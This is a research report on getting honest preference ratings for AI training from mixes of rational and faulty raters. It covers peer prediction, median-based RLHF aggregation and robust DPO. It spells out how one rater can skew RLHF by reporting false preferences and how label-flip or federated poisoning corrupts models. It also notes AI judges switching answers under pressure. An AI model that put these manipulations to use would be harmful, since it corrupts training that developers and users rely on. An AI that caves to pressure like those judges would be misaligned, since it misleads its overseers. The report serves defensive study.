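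The method assumes that reliable raters broadly agree about which items are best. Each rater judges only a few items, so two raters will rarely have judged the same one, and the manager can't compare raters in pairs. An algorithm fills in the missing ratings by looking for large groups of raters with similar tastes. If 30 per cent of raters are reliable, there can be at most three separate groups of that size. The manager then rates a few random items and relies on the raters whose estimated favourites do best by those ratings. The manager has to do this after everyone else has finished, so that faulty raters can't adapt to the checks.

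Without these checks, the task would be impossible whenever fewer than half the raters are reliable. The faulty raters could copy the reliable raters' behaviour but with the items shuffled, as if they were all honestly rating a different collection. They would then agree with one another as well as the reliable raters do, so no one could tell from the ratings which group to trust.

In this report's terms, Steinhardt and colleagues provide an outcome guarantee but no incentive guarantee. They assume that some raters are reliable but don't give anyone a reason to be reliable. If rational raters paid a flat fee click at random, they join the unreliable group, and the remaining raters have to do more work.

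Checks can also create incentives. Lehmann notes that if a payment rule makes honesty the best strategy when the company verifies every answer, it still does so when the company verifies only a small, random share. A rater's pay then doesn't depend on other raters, so no number of faulty raters can distort it. But the bonus has to increase as checks become rarer. Suppose a careful look requires effort worth 3 cents and raises a rater's chance of being right from 50 to 80 per cent. If the company checks one answer in 20, the bonus for an answer verified as correct has to be at least $2.

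This works only if the company can establish the right answer. Schoenebeck and colleagues point out that questions with known answers can be expensive to prepare and may not exist for matters of opinion.

### What happened when people played for money

In theory, a behaviour can be an equilibrium, but raters still have to choose it. *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) tested this with nearly 2,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. In each round, players secretly received either M&M's or gummy bears from a house that gave out the two candies in proportions the players had been told. They then told a clown which candy they had, and the clown paid them according to everyone's claims. Players could not talk to each other, but over the 20 or 30 rounds they saw a summary of earlier claims.

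There were four versions of peer prediction, with three or four players per game. The table shows the average payment per round if everyone is honest, the payment if everyone makes the same claim, and how the games ended.

| Version | Honesty pays | Same claim pays | How the games ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming M&M's pays best | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | 46% with everyone claiming M&M's, at most 5% honest |
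| Both claims pay equally | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% with everyone claiming gummy bears, under 4% honest |
| Identical claims are not an equilibrium | $0.90 | $0.80 | Under 5% with three players against one, none honest |
| Identical claims pay very little | $0.50 | $0.15 | Under 2% with everyone claiming M&M's, none honest |

In a fifth version, individual players received a flat 90 cents per round whatever they said. Two-thirds told the truth in every round. Gao and colleagues suggest that honesty was the easiest option, and that peer prediction had prompted players to look for a more profitable strategy. They conclude that peer prediction may do harm when telling the truth takes no more effort than behaving strategically.

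These were older mechanisms, which don't compare answers across questions. A mutual-information payment would have given players nothing for making the same claim in every round. But removing the most obvious bad equilibrium is not enough to make people honest. The last version in the table also made identical claims pay much less than honesty, yet only 16 per cent told the truth throughout. Players earned 57 cents a round on average, more than the 50 cents they could have expected if everyone had been honest.

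Lehmann, who reviewed more than 25 mechanisms, thinks the experiment was unusually favourable to flat pay, because the players could learn to coordinate over many rounds and could find out the truth just by looking at their candy. A flat fee may do worse when raters have to study something difficult. More encouragingly, Garcin and Faltings (2014) found in *Swissnoise* that peer prediction could perform about as well as prediction markets on an online polling platform. But Lehmann considers the evidence too weak to recommend these mechanisms for practical use yet, partly because most participants can't understand them.

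Several studies avoided this difficulty by telling participants that honesty would earn them the most, without explaining how the payments worked. According to Lehmann, this works fairly reliably. In one experiment by Weaver and Prelec, people asked hypothetically how much of their earnings they would donate named 77 per cent on average, while those who really had to donate gave 44 per cent. A third group was also asked hypothetically, but was told that honest answers paid best, and named 47 per cent. But what participants are told may be false, since honesty pays best only if the other participants are honest and the theory's assumptions hold. People who discover this may stop believing the claim, and a faulty rater has no reason to care about it.

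### Agreeing on the wrong thing

The data-processing inequality assumes that raters base their reports on the opinions the company wants to know. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* notes that they could coordinate on something else they can all observe. Suppose students grade one another's essays as good or bad, with the same rates of agreement as in Rosa's example. Honest grading earns them 0.3. If they grade essays above the median length as good and the rest as bad, they agree perfectly and earn 0.5 without reading the essays.

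This can happen without any faulty raters, and a robust estimate doesn't help, because the students' reports really are closely related. The risk is greatest when an easy clue is obvious to everyone. In *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, Shnayder and Parkes included coordination on such low-information signals in simulations based on three million peer assessments from edX, an online course platform. A company could reduce the risk by checking some of the essays itself.

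### Raters who care about the decision

All the payment schemes above assume that rational raters care only about the money. Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023), in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, study experts who also care how their reports are used. In their example, a city asks climate scientists how likely a severe storm is and uses their answers to decide how much to spend on flood barriers. A scientist with ties to a construction company may exaggerate the risk, while one whose property would lose value if the city built a barrier nearby may play it down.

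The city can later see whether the storm came and pay the experts for accuracy, which is easier than peer prediction. Wüthrich and colleagues nevertheless prove that no payment rule with a limited budget can always produce the decision that the experts' true beliefs call for, unless the decision ignores their beliefs altogether. Suppose the city spends ℓ times the average reported probability. Let B be its budget for paying n experts, and let S be the sum of the experts' personal stakes, measured per unit of spending. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the decision can then be wrong by at least

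Sℓ²/(Bn).

They also construct a payment rule that does about as well as this bound allows by concentrating rewards where the decision is most sensitive to the reports. Doubling the budget halves the possible error, and so does doubling the number of experts if the added experts have no stake in the decision. But if every expert has the same stake, S grows in proportion to n, and a larger group doesn't reduce the bound.

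The result is more favourable when the stakes come from an outsider who pays bribes. If the outsider gains v for each unit of spending, a budget somewhat above vℓ²/n makes bribery unprofitable, so the experts report truthfully and the city makes the right decision. A larger group does help here, because the outsider has to bribe more people to have the same effect.

Wüthrich and colleagues know of no peer-prediction model that can handle outside interests of this kind. In Rosa's example, with payments of $20 times the measure, she loses $2.40 by changing a fifth of her answers at random. If distorting the labels is worth $3 to her, she will do it. She loses nothing if she reverses all her answers instead.

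A company could treat everyone with an outside interest as faulty, since the mechanisms for mixed crowds allow faulty raters to have any aims. But the limits of 1/900 and 1/2,700 would then apply to all these people together, including those with only a mild preference about the result. If one rater in a hundred has a strong enough interest to lie, neither mechanism's guarantee holds.

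## What has been proved for training AI on preferences from such raters?

Paying raters for honesty may fail when they care more about the finished AI model than about the money. Kleine Buening and colleagues rely on the median instead. In their setup, each of n raters compares m pairs of answers and wants the finished model to do well by their own standards. The developer wants to maximize social welfare, measured as the average score across all raters.

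The proofs assume that rewards are linear, meaning that a rater's score for an answer is a weighted sum of d known features, such as accuracy, length and humour. The weights differ between raters and may be negative. A strategic rater chooses false weights and makes every comparison as if they were real.

### How one rater can ruin an existing method

One existing method estimates each rater's weights and then looks for the model with the highest average score. In a numerical version of an example from Kleine Buening and colleagues, ten raters care only about accuracy, with a weight of 1. An eleventh rater, Tom, only wants answers to mention his employer, also with a weight of 1. The model can give one of two answers:

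| | Accuracy | Mentions employer | Emojis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer B | 0 | 0.01 | 0.999 |

Answer A is worth 9.9 to the raters in total. Answer B is worth only 0.01, all of it to Tom, because nobody cares about emojis.

If Tom is truthful, the method chooses A. But he can pretend to love emojis by almost always picking the answer with more of them. If this gives him an estimated weight of 10, B appears to be worth 9.99 and the method chooses it. Tom can outweigh ten people because consistent choices indicate a strong preference under the Bradley–Terry model, and honest raters with a weight of 1 are much less consistent.

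Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single strategic rater can destroy almost all the welfare in this way. They also show that raters can manipulate MaxMin-RLHF, a method that maximises the score of the least satisfied rater. Suppose one answer gives two raters 0.5 each, while another gives the first rater 0.75 and the second 0.375. If both raters report honestly, the method chooses the first answer because its lowest score is higher. But if the first rater reports a score of 0 for that answer, the method chooses the second, which he prefers.

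### What strategyproofness costs

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any method that nobody can manipulate performs badly in some cases. With n raters, each of whose favourite answer is worth 1 to them, the average score can fall short of the best possible by at least (n − 1)/n. In relative terms, the method may achieve only 1/n of the best possible score.

The proof treats the possible answers as candidates in an election and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. This shows that almost the only methods that give raters no reason to lie are dictatorships, in which one rater's favourite answer always wins. Suppose there are ten raters, and the dictator's favourite answer is worth 1 to her and nothing to anyone else. Another answer is worth 0.99 to her and 1 to each of the others. The method chooses her favourite, so total welfare is 1 instead of 9.99.

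Choosing the dictator at random doesn't solve the problem. Suppose each of the ten raters has a different favourite, worth 1 to that rater and nothing to the others, but they all share a second choice worth 0.99 to each of them. Any dictator would pick their own favourite, for a total value of 1, while the shared choice would give 9.9. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help either, because the result holds even if the developer knows every rater's reported preferences exactly.

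### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

To avoid this result, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the models that the developer can choose from. They assume that the developer can set the average level of each feature independently, anywhere between a minimum and a maximum, so the possible combinations form a box. This rules out the cases above in which the developer could please one rater only by giving up what another wanted.

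With a box, the best model for any set of weights has as much as possible of every feature with a positive weight and as little as possible of every feature with a negative one. The developer therefore chooses between two options for each feature. Suppose five raters have weights of −2, −1, 0.5, 1 and 3 on humour. The median is 0.5, so the developer makes the model as humorous as possible. As with the bus stop, nobody can move the median to their own advantage, so truthful reporting is a dominant strategy if raters can report their weights directly.

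In practice, the developer has to estimate the weights from comparisons. The algorithm, called the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, works as follows:

1. For each rater, find the weights that make that rater's choices most likely. These are the maximum likelihood estimate, or MLE.
2. Around each estimate, mark out a region that very probably contains the weights the rater was using. More comparisons make this region smaller.
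3. Take one set of weights from each rater's region and calculate the median for every feature. Doing this for all possible selections gives a set of possible medians.
4. Score each available model by whichever possible median is least favourable to it.
5. Choose the model with the highest such score.

The last two steps make the method pessimistic. They prevent the developer from choosing a model that looks good only because there is little data about it.

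### How strong are the guarantees?

Estimation errors mean that the algorithm is only approximately strategyproof. With probability at least 1 − δ, the most a rater can gain by misreporting is a constant times

κ √((d + log(n/δ))/m).

Here κ measures how poorly the rater's comparisons cover the models that the developer could choose. For example, κ is very large if a rater hardly ever sees two answers that differ in humour. Raters can't influence κ, because it depends on which answers they see, not on which they prefer.

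A rater might still gain by exaggerating. If someone likes humour slightly, an estimation error could make them appear to dislike it, and reporting a stronger preference makes this less likely. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that such exaggeration does not weaken their welfare guarantee, since it only makes the direction of a real preference clearer.

Halving the bound on the gain takes four times as many comparisons, and the bound may be too weak to be useful for realistic numbers of comparisons. Its constant grows exponentially with the range of possible scores, and if scores can lie between −5 and 5, it includes a factor of about 150. With 20 features and κ = 1, each rater would have to make about 450,000 comparisons before the bound fell to one point, even ignoring the logarithm and the remaining constants. The actual gain may be much smaller than the bound, but the theorem doesn't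 show this.

A second theorem concerns welfare. If all raters are truthful, the average score falls short of the best possible by at most

C₁ √(d log(n/δ)/n) + C₂ κ* n √((d + log(n/δ))/m),

where C₁ and C₂ are constants. The quantity κ* is similar to κ but concerns only the best model, so the data don't have to cover every model well. The same bound holds if every rater uses a dominant strategy.

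The first term reflects the difference between the median and the average. It shrinks as the number of raters grows only if the median weight approaches the average weight, as it does when preferences are spread symmetrically. Suppose 60 per cent of raters have a weight of −1 on some feature and 40 per cent have a weight of 10. The median is about −1 and the average about 3.4, however many raters there are, so the algorithm will minimise the feature even though maximising it would give much higher welfare.

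The second term comes from estimation errors and grows with the number of raters. If a developer hires 100 raters instead of ten, each has to make roughly 100 times as many comparisons to keep this term constant. This may overstate the problem, because Kleine Buening and colleagues also give a lower bound on the loss under any method, and that bound doesn't increase with the number of raters.

### What happens if some raters are faulty?

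The incentive theorem holds whatever data the other n − 1 raters provide, so a rational rater has little to gain by lying even if all the others are faulty. The welfare theorem assumes that all the raters are truthful or use dominant strategies, so it doesn't guarantee a good outcome when some are faulty.

No published theorem appears to fill this gap, but the median's bound on faulty reports suggests what one might look like. Suppose there are 101 raters, ten of them faulty, and the developer knows everyone's reported weights. If 51 honest raters want more humour and 40 want less, the median weight on humour is positive whatever the faulty raters report. If the honest raters are split 50 to 41, the faulty ones can reverse the decision. In general, for an odd number of raters, faulty raters cannot reverse the decision on a feature if the honest majority outnumbers the honest minority by more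 than f, the number of faulty raters.

The same argument works with estimated weights if the honest majority's preferences are clear enough. Suppose 51 honest raters each have an estimated region in which every weight on humour is positive. Then every possible median is also positive, so the algorithm makes the model as humorous as possible.

When the honest raters are more evenly divided, the harm depends on how strong their preferences are. If their weights follow a bell curve and a tenth of a very large crowd is faulty, the earlier limit of about 0.14 standard deviations applies to the median, so the faulty raters can reverse a feature only if its average weight is that close to zero. If each feature ranges from −1 to 1, reversing one lowers average welfare by at most 0.28 standard deviations. But the faulty raters could reverse several features at once, and neither more comparisons nor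 more raters would prevent this if a tenth were still faulty.

If honest raters' weights don't follow a bell curve, the loss can be much larger. For example, if 50 honest raters have a weight of 10 on a feature and 41 have a weight of −1, their average is about 5, but ten faulty raters can make the algorithm minimise the feature. Any welfare theorem that allows for faulty raters would therefore need an assumption about how honest preferences are distributed.

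### Why simply pooling comparisons can be strategyproof

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, reach a more favourable conclusion about ordinary preference training, in which developers usually pool all the comparisons and ignore who made them. Like Kleine Buening and colleagues, they assume linear rewards. They also assume that users ask the finished model the same kinds of question that the raters saw.

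Under these assumptions, training on pooled comparisons has the same average effect on each person's welfare as a lottery that picks a random rater for each question and gives the answer that rater would choose. If raters always choose the answer they prefer, nobody can gain by misreporting. Tom no longer benefits from pretending to love emojis, because each of his comparisons counts only once, however consistent he is.

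This is consistent with the earlier examples, which concern methods that estimate each rater's weights and then search for the best model. The equivalence with a lottery holds only if the model varies its answers, much as the raters' choices vary. A developer who trains the model to give only the highest-scoring answer loses this guarantee. The guarantee also becomes approximate when raters sometimes choose the answer they like less.

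Wojtowicz and colleagues don't consider faulty raters, but their result implies a limit on the harm such raters can do. If the lottery gives all n raters the same chance of selection, f faulty raters decide an expected share f/n of the answers. They can therefore reduce anyone's expected welfare by at most f/n of the difference between the best and the worst possible model for that person. With five faulty raters out of 100, the limit is 5 per cent of that difference. Truthful reporting remains a dominant strategy for the other raters.

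However, Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that such a lottery can lose almost all the achievable welfare even if nobody is faulty. This happens when a few people feel strongly about something and a large majority weakly prefers the opposite. The lottery usually follows the majority because it ignores how much people care.

No such extreme case appeared in four sets of real preferences, including one from 2,387 people comparing AI answers. The lottery lost only a limited share of the possible welfare, but some of these people would still have been worse off than with a model that picked between answers at random.

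### Methods for corrupted comparisons

Research on corrupted data focuses on outcomes rather than incentives. In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025, first released in 2024), Mandal, Nika and colleagues assume that an attacker manipulates a share ε of the data. According to Kleine Buening and colleagues, the attacker may change both the raters' choices and the recorded features of what they compared.

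Such methods aim to limit the loss as ε grows. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) notes that in closely related learning problems with linear rewards, the best possible bound on the loss is proportional to ε, the corrupted share. The paper extends this research to systems with several decision-makers, such as self-driving cars, and looks for a Nash equilibrium between them. Its strategic agents are these decision-makers, not the raters.

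Much of the newer work concerns direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without first fitting a reward model. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) divides the robust versions of DPO into two groups. Some assume a particular pattern of errors, such as raters reversing a known share of their choices, which may be unrealistic. Others optimize for the worst distribution of preferences within some distance of the observed data, which can be too cautious.

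*Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (2025) deals with corrupted preferences, models that exploit flaws in the reward model, and models that learn to give long answers. Its methods cover both DPO and training with a separate reward model.

A developer can also try to find the bad comparisons. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback Through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa et al., 2025) proposes a method that detects mislabelled comparisons without a trusted sample. The paper reports that Anthropic's public HH-RLHF dataset contains substantial errors, and that removing the suspect comparisons improved the results of several training methods.

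*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) considers an attacker who reverses selected comparisons. Reversing one comparison shifts its contribution to training by an amount that doesn't depend on the model's current settings. Its method, Trim-K, removes the K comparisons with the greatest impact and trains on the rest. A softer version keeps them but gives them less weight.

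Some developers replace human raters with a panel of language models. *RoPoLL* (2026) gives guarantees for combining the judgements of such a panel when some of them are corrupted. Because each judge is expensive, panels usually have only 3 to 13 members, so the guarantees have to work for small groups. The analysis does not yet cover correlated errors, although models may well make the same mistakes.

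These guarantees depend on the share of comparisons that are false, but none of them gives raters a reason to be honest. Suppose that 100 raters make equal numbers of comparisons and five of them are faulty. If the others are honest, at most 5 per cent of the comparisons are false. If 30 of the others misreport a fifth of their comparisons for their own benefit, the share can rise to 11 per cent, and a developer who prepared for only 5 per cent no longer has a guarantee.

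Filtering can also remove honest disagreement, since a method that assumes one correct ranking of the answers treats an unusual taste as an error.

### Attempts to deal with incentives and faults together

As of October 2026, no published paper appears to prove both guarantees for preference data from a mix of rational and faulty raters. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026), a review of machine learning methods that combine people's preferences, still lists incentive guarantees and robustness to strategic manipulation as open problems.

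Some work on preference data deals only with incentives. Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, model raters who choose both how much effort to put in and whether to report truthfully. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses peer prediction to evaluate and train language models. It proves that honesty is approximately an equilibrium in a large enough group if the agents' prior beliefs are drawn independently from the same distribution. Faulty agents who coordinate their reports would not meet this condition.

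The closest attempts to handle both self-interested and faulty participants come from neighbouring fields. *A Bayesian Incentive Mechanism for Poison-Resilient Federated Learning* (Commey, Sarpong and colleagues, 2025) studies clients who train a shared model on their own data, including malicious clients who train on false labels. The server tests each client's updated model on 200 examples with known labels. If the error is below a threshold, the server pays the client 10 and includes the update in the average. Otherwise, it rejects the update and pays nothing. Every client bears a cost of 2.

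An honest client therefore earns about 8, while a malicious one loses 2. Commey and colleagues conclude that poisoning the model is irrational, but they assume that malicious clients have the same payoff function as everyone else, payment minus cost. A faulty agent in the usual sense may not care about money, so we can't infer from the theorem what such an agent will do.

The experiments used 100 simulated clients and two sets of pictures, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing. The table shows the percentage of pictures that the final model classified correctly.

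| Method | Digits, 30% malicious | Digits, 50% malicious | Clothing, 30% malicious | Clothing, 50% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary averaging | 95.3 | 43.5 | 80.7 | 35.4 |
| Krum | 85.3 | 81.6 | 73.7 | 0.3 |
| Payment and testing | 97.0 | 96.7 | 81.9 | 80.7 |

These results are evidence that the test works, but not that the payments do. The simulated attackers kept submitting bad updates even though they lost money every time, and the server kept rejecting them. An attacker who made subtler changes might pass the test.

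The payments may not motivate rational clients to do the work either. A client could return the server's current model without any training. Whenever that model is good enough to pass the test, the client would collect the 10 and save most of the cost. The theorems compare honest training with poisoning and with not taking part, but not with this strategy.

The mechanism also depends on trusted examples, which may not exist when raters compare answers on matters of taste.

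Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, give accurate workers more influence over time instead of using payments. In one of their examples, drivers judge which of two AI-generated traffic reports is correct. The platform combines their answers, later checks the actual traffic conditions using road sensors, and adjusts the weight it gives each worker's answers. Workers want to increase their long-term influence or payment, so a false report that lowers their weight is against their interests.

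Hao and Duan prove that workers report truthfully and that the total loss from not knowing in advance who is most accurate grows in proportion to √T over T rounds. The average loss per round therefore shrinks toward zero as T grows. Under the median, the total loss can grow in proportion to T, because the median never gives the most accurate worker full control.

Hao and Duan's guarantee of truthfulness covers selfish workers, but not workers who may behave arbitrarily. A malicious worker could report accurately for a long time and then use the influence gained to do damage. The method also requires the platform to check reports later against a correct answer, and Hao and Duan acknowledge that such checks are unavailable for ordinary crowdsourcing tasks.

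Chakarov, Tsoy and colleagues (2024), in *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, consider clients who want a shared model to suit their own data. In each round, every client sends a gradient, the change to the model that would reduce its own errors fastest, and the server averages these gradients. A client with unusual data can pull the model towards its own needs by exaggerating its gradient.

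In one of their examples, four clients choose a single number x. Their ideal values are 0, 1, 2 and 0.5, and the third client cares three times as much as the others about the distance from its ideal. If everyone is truthful, training leads to x = 1.25. If the first client triples its gradients, x is about 0.94 instead. The first client's loss falls from 1.56 to 0.88, while the third client's loss rises from 3.69 to 5.39.

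To discourage this, the server charges each client an amount proportional to

(squared size of its gradient) − (average squared size of the others' gradients).

Tripling a gradient multiplies its squared size by nine, so the charge for exaggerating rises quickly. The charges add up to zero, so the server makes no profit from them. With suitable charges, truthful reporting is approximately the best strategy for a client if all the others are truthful. The proof that training reaches a good model also assumes that everyone is approximately truthful. A faulty client who ignores the charges could still send an enormous gradient and move the average arbitrarily far.

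Chakarov and colleagues also tested the payments with a coordinate-wise median instead of the average, combining an incentive scheme with a robust rule. Exaggeration had less effect under the median, and the payments still made it unprofitable. But these tests had only three clients, one who exaggerated and two who always told the truth.

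## Do the assumptions of these models hold for people who rate AI outputs?

The guarantees described so far hold only if a company's raters fit certain assumptions. In a simulation, the researcher decides how many participants cheat and how, but a company that collects preferences has to find this out. AI companies publish little about their raters, so much of the evidence comes from researchers who hire similar people for surveys and labelling tasks.

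### Does anyone know how many raters are faulty?

Eliaz's mechanism and the Byzantine-Altruistic-Rational (BAR) protocols work only if the number of faulty agents stays under a known bound. Aiyer and colleagues could justify such a bound because they designed their service for places like dormitories and offices, where a false identity is hard to obtain, and not for networks that anyone can join.

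Preference collection lies somewhere in between. Some ratings come from a chatbot's users and some from other language models, but developers also rely on contractors they often don't hire themselves. Tech Policy Press' *Data work is too secretive* reports that a Dutch investigation found at least 30 outsourcing firms and online platforms supplying data workers to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Big technology companies usually don't disclose which suppliers they use. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that OpenAI has thousands of contractors, and International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* cites an internal document indicating that some projects involve more than 10,000.

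Platforms check identities. Outlier, one of the largest recruiters, collects government ID, selfies and possibly biometric data, according to DeleteMe's *Is Outlier AI a scam?*. But a verified account can still be sold. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts, which buyers want because companies such as Outlier pay much more in Europe than in the Global South. Business Insider found at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to real and fake accounts, as quoted in Briefly's *AI training is booming*. Meta removed about 40 groups and posts after the journalists reported them.

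The trade in accounts weakens the protection that controlled membership gave the backup service, even though someone who buys an account to earn a higher wage may rate answers well. Expulsion matters less if a banned rater can buy another account, and one buyer can hold several accounts at once. International Business Times mentions pay of more than $50 an hour on some assignments. At that rate, someone who bought an account for $400 would earn the money back in eight hours.

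Estimates of the share of faulty raters vary widely. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* recruited 5,200 survey respondents from ten platforms. It detected automated respondents in 11 to 16 per cent of cases on Amazon Mechanical Turk, but in 1 per cent or less on the other platforms. Differences in quality between human respondents were several times more important than the presence of automated ones. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), the survey company Prolific funded the study and employs its lead author. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who declined to take part, objects that outsiders can't verify the results because Prolific has not released its detection tool. The respondents also had high approval ratings from earlier work, so a newly recruited crowd may do worse.

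*Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) reports that 23 of the 41 crowdworkers hired to judge whether "they" referred to one person or several (56 per cent) had to be disregarded because of inattention and poor work. The group was small, but it shows that faulty raters can be in the majority. The crowdworkers nominally cost $41 per 100 examples but $93 per 100 usable ones, while local students cost $69.

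A bound on the number of faulty raters doesn't cover errors that arise after the raters have done their work. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. Nobody noticed the bug for months, and correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of all examples.

### Do raters make their mistakes independently?

A designer who doesn't know the number of faulty raters could try to estimate it. Eliaz suggests, for later research, a model in which each agent has a small probability of being faulty. If each of 1,000 raters is faulty with probability 5 per cent, independently of the others, about 50 will be faulty, and the chance of more than 75 is below one in a thousand, so a bound of 75 would be quite safe. The bound could fail if many raters went wrong together, as happens when they pass their work to the same chatbot.

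Many crowdworkers use chatbots for written answers. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Of these 100, 44 had seen answers they attributed to a language model, and 14 of those 44 had noticed very similar answers from several workers. The Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a survey of about 800 Prolific users in which roughly a quarter said they sometimes used AI to help with open-ended questions, and fewer than 10 per cent said they did so very often. According to CADE's *Study finds AI-generated responses flooding research platforms*, researchers at the Max Planck Institute found that nearly half of their respondents had copied and pasted answers, though pasting is only indirect evidence of AI use.

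Choosing the better of two short answers takes less effort than writing one, so raters have less to gain from using a chatbot. But they may also have to read long technical answers or explain their choice. An OpenAI contractor quoted by International Business Times said that colleagues use AI "all the time" and that the company regularly dismisses people for it.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often language models make the same mistakes when they compare answers. They tested ten judges, made up of five openly available models with two sets of instructions each, on 1,133 pairs for which they had trusted labels. The average correlation between two judges' errors, ρ, was 0.21. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent judges,

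n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

which is about 3.5 for these ten. If the correlation stayed the same, even 1,000 judges would count as fewer than five. Hossain and colleagues stress that this number describes how precisely the panel measures an average, not how often its majority is right.

More capable models were more accurate but shared more of their remaining errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each agreed with the trusted labels on 91 to 93 per cent of pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found a similar problem with nine models on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would all have been wrong on fewer than one. On three datasets,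 the models were equivalent to 2.2 to 2.5 independent judges, compared with 4.0 to 5.8 for human annotators, so people's errors were also correlated, but less strongly.

Raters may still share many errors even if they use different chatbots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors among models from the same developer. But among the most capable models that Hossain and colleagues tested, models from different companies shared about as many errors as models from the same company.

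Suppose that 300 of 1,000 raters copy the same chatbot, which picks the wrong answer on one question in 20. The chatbot causes 300 wrong reports on that question and none on the other 19. Those 300 reports exceed a bound of 30 per question, even though the chatbot causes only 15 wrong reports per question on average.

The theorems about fault-tolerant implementation and the median allow faulty agents to coordinate, so shared errors don't invalidate them as long as the number of faulty agents stays under the bound. Methods that infer the correct answers from raters' error rates are more vulnerable, because they assume that non-faulty raters make mistakes independently.

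### Do designers know what raters want?

Under the BAR model, the designer knows what rational agents value. For paid raters, this is most obviously money. SOMO, a Dutch non-profit that studies multinational corporations, says that crowdwork platforms pay per task and only if the client approves the work. This gives raters a reason to find out what answer whoever reviews their work expects, which may not be the one the raters prefer.

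HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* summarises New Scientist interviews with AI trainers. One worker uses ChatGPT for her tasks and blames low pay and short contracts. Another started using a chatbot to check her work against the guidelines because she was terrified of losing her income. These workers fit the definition of a rational agent because a mechanism designer can predict such behaviour and respond with better contracts or more checks.

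Another contractor told Cox's outlet, 404 Media, that they either choose at random or deliberately pick the worst answer. Choosing at random saves effort, so a rational rater might do it if nobody checks. But finding the worst answer takes about as much work as finding the best, so money and effort don't explain deliberately picking it. The same person can apparently switch between rational and faulty behavior from one task to the next.

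There is less evidence about raters who want to influence the model, although Kleine Buening and colleagues build their theory around them. In a project with 10,000 contractors, a single rater has little influence unless the method lets one person outweigh many others. Users, volunteers and people with a commercial interest in what the model recommends may care more about influencing it. A company that can't tell which raters want money and which want influence doesn't know which theory to apply.

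AI judges have no use for payment, and their choices can depend on how someone questions them. In one of Wu's experiments, 13 models chose between two answers and then faced explicit pressure to switch. The median model switched 91 per cent of the time.

### Can raters know one another's preferences?

In Eliaz's general mechanism, everyone announces everyone else's preferences. Raters in a large project are mostly strangers, and their own opinions tell them little about each other's. When Wu asked 50 people on Prolific to compare answers from Anthropic's public HH-RLHF dataset, they agreed with the existing labels only 56 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Anthropic's researchers had agreed with the original raters 63 per cent of the time.

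Raters can better predict each other's ratings when one answer is clearly wrong or dangerous. Detailed guidelines may also help, because everyone then applies the same standard. Eliaz's simpler version, in which all non-faulty agents have the same preferences and report a single ranking, could work in these cases. But if the guidelines determine the answer, the company is measuring how well raters follow guidelines it already knows.

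### Are the comparisons similar enough?

The payments that Schoenebeck and colleagues designed require tasks that are "a priori similar", meaning that the raters' opinions are related in the same way on every task. This is plausible for a thousand pictures that may or may not show a bus, but less so for a preference dataset, which can contain programming problems, medical questions and jokes. For instance, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 averaged 92 per cent accuracy on a general set of comparisons but only 71 per cent on one about safety.

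Mixing different kinds of task weakens the incentives. Suppose half of Rosa's comparisons have a clearly better answer, and she and Sam agree on 95 per cent of these. The other half are matters of taste, and they agree on 55 per cent. If each rater picks the left and right answers equally often, the mutual-information payment across all the comparisons is 0.25. If Rosa tosses a coin on the matters of taste, the payment falls only to 0.225, so she loses a tenth of her pay but saves half the work. The model's assumption that raters treat every task in the same way rules out this strategy, but Rosa can easily see which questions are matters of taste.

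Chatbots create a further problem, because raters who copy the same one agree far more than raters who think for themselves. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, adapt peer prediction to handle this. The company also gets a chatbot's answers to the questions and groups the questions by those answers. Within each group, a rater gains a point when their answer matches a peer's answer to the same question and loses one when it matches the peer's answer to a different question, much as in Liu and Wei's scheme. If both raters copy the chatbot, they give the same answer throughout the group, so the gains and losses cancel out.

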